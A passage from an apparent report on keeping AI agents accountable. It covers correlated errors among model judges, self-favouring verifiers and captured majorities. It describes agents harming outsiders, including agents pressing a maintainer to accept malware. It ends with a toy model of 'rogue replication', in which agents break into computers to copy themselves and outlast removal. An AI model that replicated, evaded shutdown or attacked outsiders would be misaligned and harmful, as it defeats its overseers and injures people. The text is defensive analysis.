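- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. The typical figure for human forecasters is between 0.1 and 0.3.
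- In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

None of these studies asked models to judge misconduct by other agents, so it is unknown how strongly their errors would correlate on that task. The errors would probably still be correlated, though, because they were on four quite different kinds of task.

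### Do different models help?

Using models from different companies is not enough to stop agents from making the same errors. In Kohli's test, errors correlated almost as strongly between models from different companies (0.389) as between models from the same company (about 0.44). The AI Village agents that searched for the imaginary list also came from more than one company.

It may be better to measure how differently the models behave. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models by testing how much one model's answers help a compression program shorten another's. Answers with more in common compress into a smaller combined file. They then measured how often each pair of models made the same mistakes on ten unrelated benchmarks. After correcting for chance, the fifth of pairs whose writing differed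 most had about half as much correlated failure as the most similar pairs. This measure is useful for choosing a panel, but even the most different pairs failed together more often than chance would predict.

A market could also use a panel to flag cases for human review instead of deciding them, by sending every case without a unanimous verdict to a person. Even a single dissenting answer can be worth checking, because on the Colombian law questions at least one of the 15 models was right 98.4% of the time. In Kohli's test, this rule would have sent 681 of the 1,000 pairs to people and still let through 29 wrong answers on which all nine models agreed. Reviewing that many cases is too much work for most markets, although a panel would probably disagree less often on clearer cases.

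Catching the remaining errors requires a different kind of judge, such as a person or a fixed test like Ethereum's comparison of signatures. People share blind spots too, but fewer. Kohli estimates that ten human answers were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes. A mixed panel can still be distributed, with each member supplying a judge. But somebody has to test whether the judges differ, because the members can't tell from the models' names.

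### A majority or a verifier in the offenders' hands

Diversity doesn't help when the offenders control the decision, as Sun's side did on Steem. Offenders may not need a majority at the start. Reid and colleagues cite experiments in which a single persuasive agent in a group debate lowered the group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points and convinced more than 30% of its members of a false answer. Sealed votes would limit this influence if the agents also judged the case without discussing it first.

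A verifier can favour offenders without being bribed or tricked. When Kim and colleagues used one model to mark other models' answers, it overrated models less accurate than itself, especially models from its own company. The judge accepts a wrong answer whenever it would have made the same mistake. An agent that runs on the same model as the verifier may therefore escape punishment for offences that the verifier would catch in another agent.

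The strongest protection against a captured majority is a power that the majority can't vote away, such as an operator's off switch or a market owner's power to freeze trading. These powers are centralized, and whoever holds them becomes a new target for capture. The main distributed alternative is a fork, but as the move to Hive showed, a fork protects the members that leave and does not stop those that stay.

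To counter a captured verifier, the market's owner can have people re-examine a random sample of its verdicts. This makes the final judgement more centralized, although peer reporting stays distributed.

### Victims outside the system

Hugging Face had no account on the agents' message board, no vote and no way to file a report. The agents could have agreed on perfect rules for treating one another fairly and still attacked Hugging Face. Correction fails at the start in such cases because the agents may not regard the harm as an offence.

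The open-source maintainer whom Anthropic's agents pressed to accept malware was an outsider too, and could refuse the code but not punish the agents. According to Anderson, the agents were copies of Mythos 5 that coordinated through public code repositories during tests by the UK's AI Security Institute.

A market could give outsiders some of these powers by letting them report its members and receive part of any forfeited stake. This would keep the mechanism distributed, and outsiders would be more willing than members to report. But the stake may be much too small to compensate outsiders who are harmed. An attack that gains an agent 10 can cost its victim 10,000, so a stake just large enough to outweigh the gain would cover a tiny part of the loss. Outsiders would also have to know which market the attacker belongs to, and it may not belong to any.

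The best available response is shutdown by the operator, backed by liability that gives the operator a reason to watch for such attacks. Shutdown depends on the operator finding out in time.

### Agents that need nothing the system can withhold

Slashing, exclusion and bad reviews all take something away from an agent. An agent that runs on stolen computers, has no deposit and wants no customers has nothing for the market to take. If it can also copy itself or start other agents, removing it may achieve little. Reid and colleagues call this "rogue replication" and note that in an open environment no party can enforce a shutdown across the whole population.

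*Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) models mathematically when such a population would grow. Crawley and Tanaka call the model a toy theory and don't claim that any existing population is close to growing this way. But it helps to work out when removing some of the agents would make the rest die out.

In the model, *N* agents work together to break into computers where they can run more agents. The joint attempt succeeds with probability *p*(*N*). A success adds *κ* new agents for every existing one. Meanwhile a fraction *μ* of the agents disappears in each round because somebody detects them, shuts them down or cuts off their resources. The expected change in one round is

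*N*[*κp*(*N*) − *μ*],

so the population grows if *p*(*N*) is above *μ*/*κ* and shrinks if it is below.

If the agents worked alone, the chance of success would not depend on *N*. Removing half of them would then only delay growth, because the rest would multiply at the same rate as before. Collaboration changes this because a larger group can search more possibilities and share what it finds. Crawley and Tanaka assume that the chance of failure falls slowly as the group grows:

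*p*(*N*) = 1 − (1 − *p*₀)(*N*/*N*₀)^(−*β*).

Here *p*₀ is the chance of success measured in a test group of *N*₀ agents, and *β* is how much the agents gain from collaborating. The population then has a critical size, below which it shrinks and above which it grows:

*N*₀[(1 − *p*₀)/(1 − *μ*/*κ*)]^(1/*β*).

In their example, a test group of 16 agents succeeds 10% of the time, growth requires 20%, and *β* is 0.035. The group of 16 would shrink, but a population above about 463 would grow. (The contagion threshold in the previous section worked differently, since it depended on how many others each agent could reach.)

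Suppose 1,000 such agents are running. Removing 500 at once would leave the population above the critical size, so it would recover. Removing 600 would leave 400, which is below the critical size, and the population would shrink until it died out.

Increasing the steady rate of losses can be even more effective. The next table changes one number at a time in the same example.

| Change | Chance of success needed for growth | Critical population |
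|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 463 |
| Losses rise by a quarter | 25% | About 2,900 |
| Losses rise by half | 30% | About 21,000 |
| The 16 agents succeed 15% of the time instead of 10% | 20% | About 90 |

If losses rose by a quarter, the 1,000 agents would already be too few, and nobody would need to organise a mass removal. Greater agent capability has the opposite effect, so a removal that worked against one generation of models might fail against the next.

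Separating the agents should help too, because three groups of about 333 that could not share discoveries would each be below the original critical size. This is an inference from the model, and it would not hold if the groups reconnected, as OpenAI's agents did after losing their first message board.

The exact numbers shouldn't guide policy, because they depend on *β*, which nobody has measured for this kind of task. If *β* were 0.1 instead of 0.035, the critical size would start at about 52, and raising losses by a quarter would increase it only to 99. Crawley and Tanaka note that OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents on one mathematics problem, but its published results on cybersecurity tasks cover groups of at most 16. The model also assumes that the agents never run out of computers to break into and that a large population is no easier to detect than a small one. If either assumption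 is wrong, growth would be harder than the model predicts.

Agents that slashing, exclusion and voting cannot reach still need computers, so the best defence is to limit their access to computing. Cloud companies can check who is renting their machines, cap spending and revoke stolen keys. Organisations that deploy agents can limit how many copies each agent may start, or use a model too weak to spread by itself. Each measure makes the population lose more agents or makes new ones harder to add.

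This effort needs no central authority, because each company can act on its own machines. However, it is the companies that carry it out, not the agents. A population driven off every careful provider's computers can still survive if enough careless providers remain.
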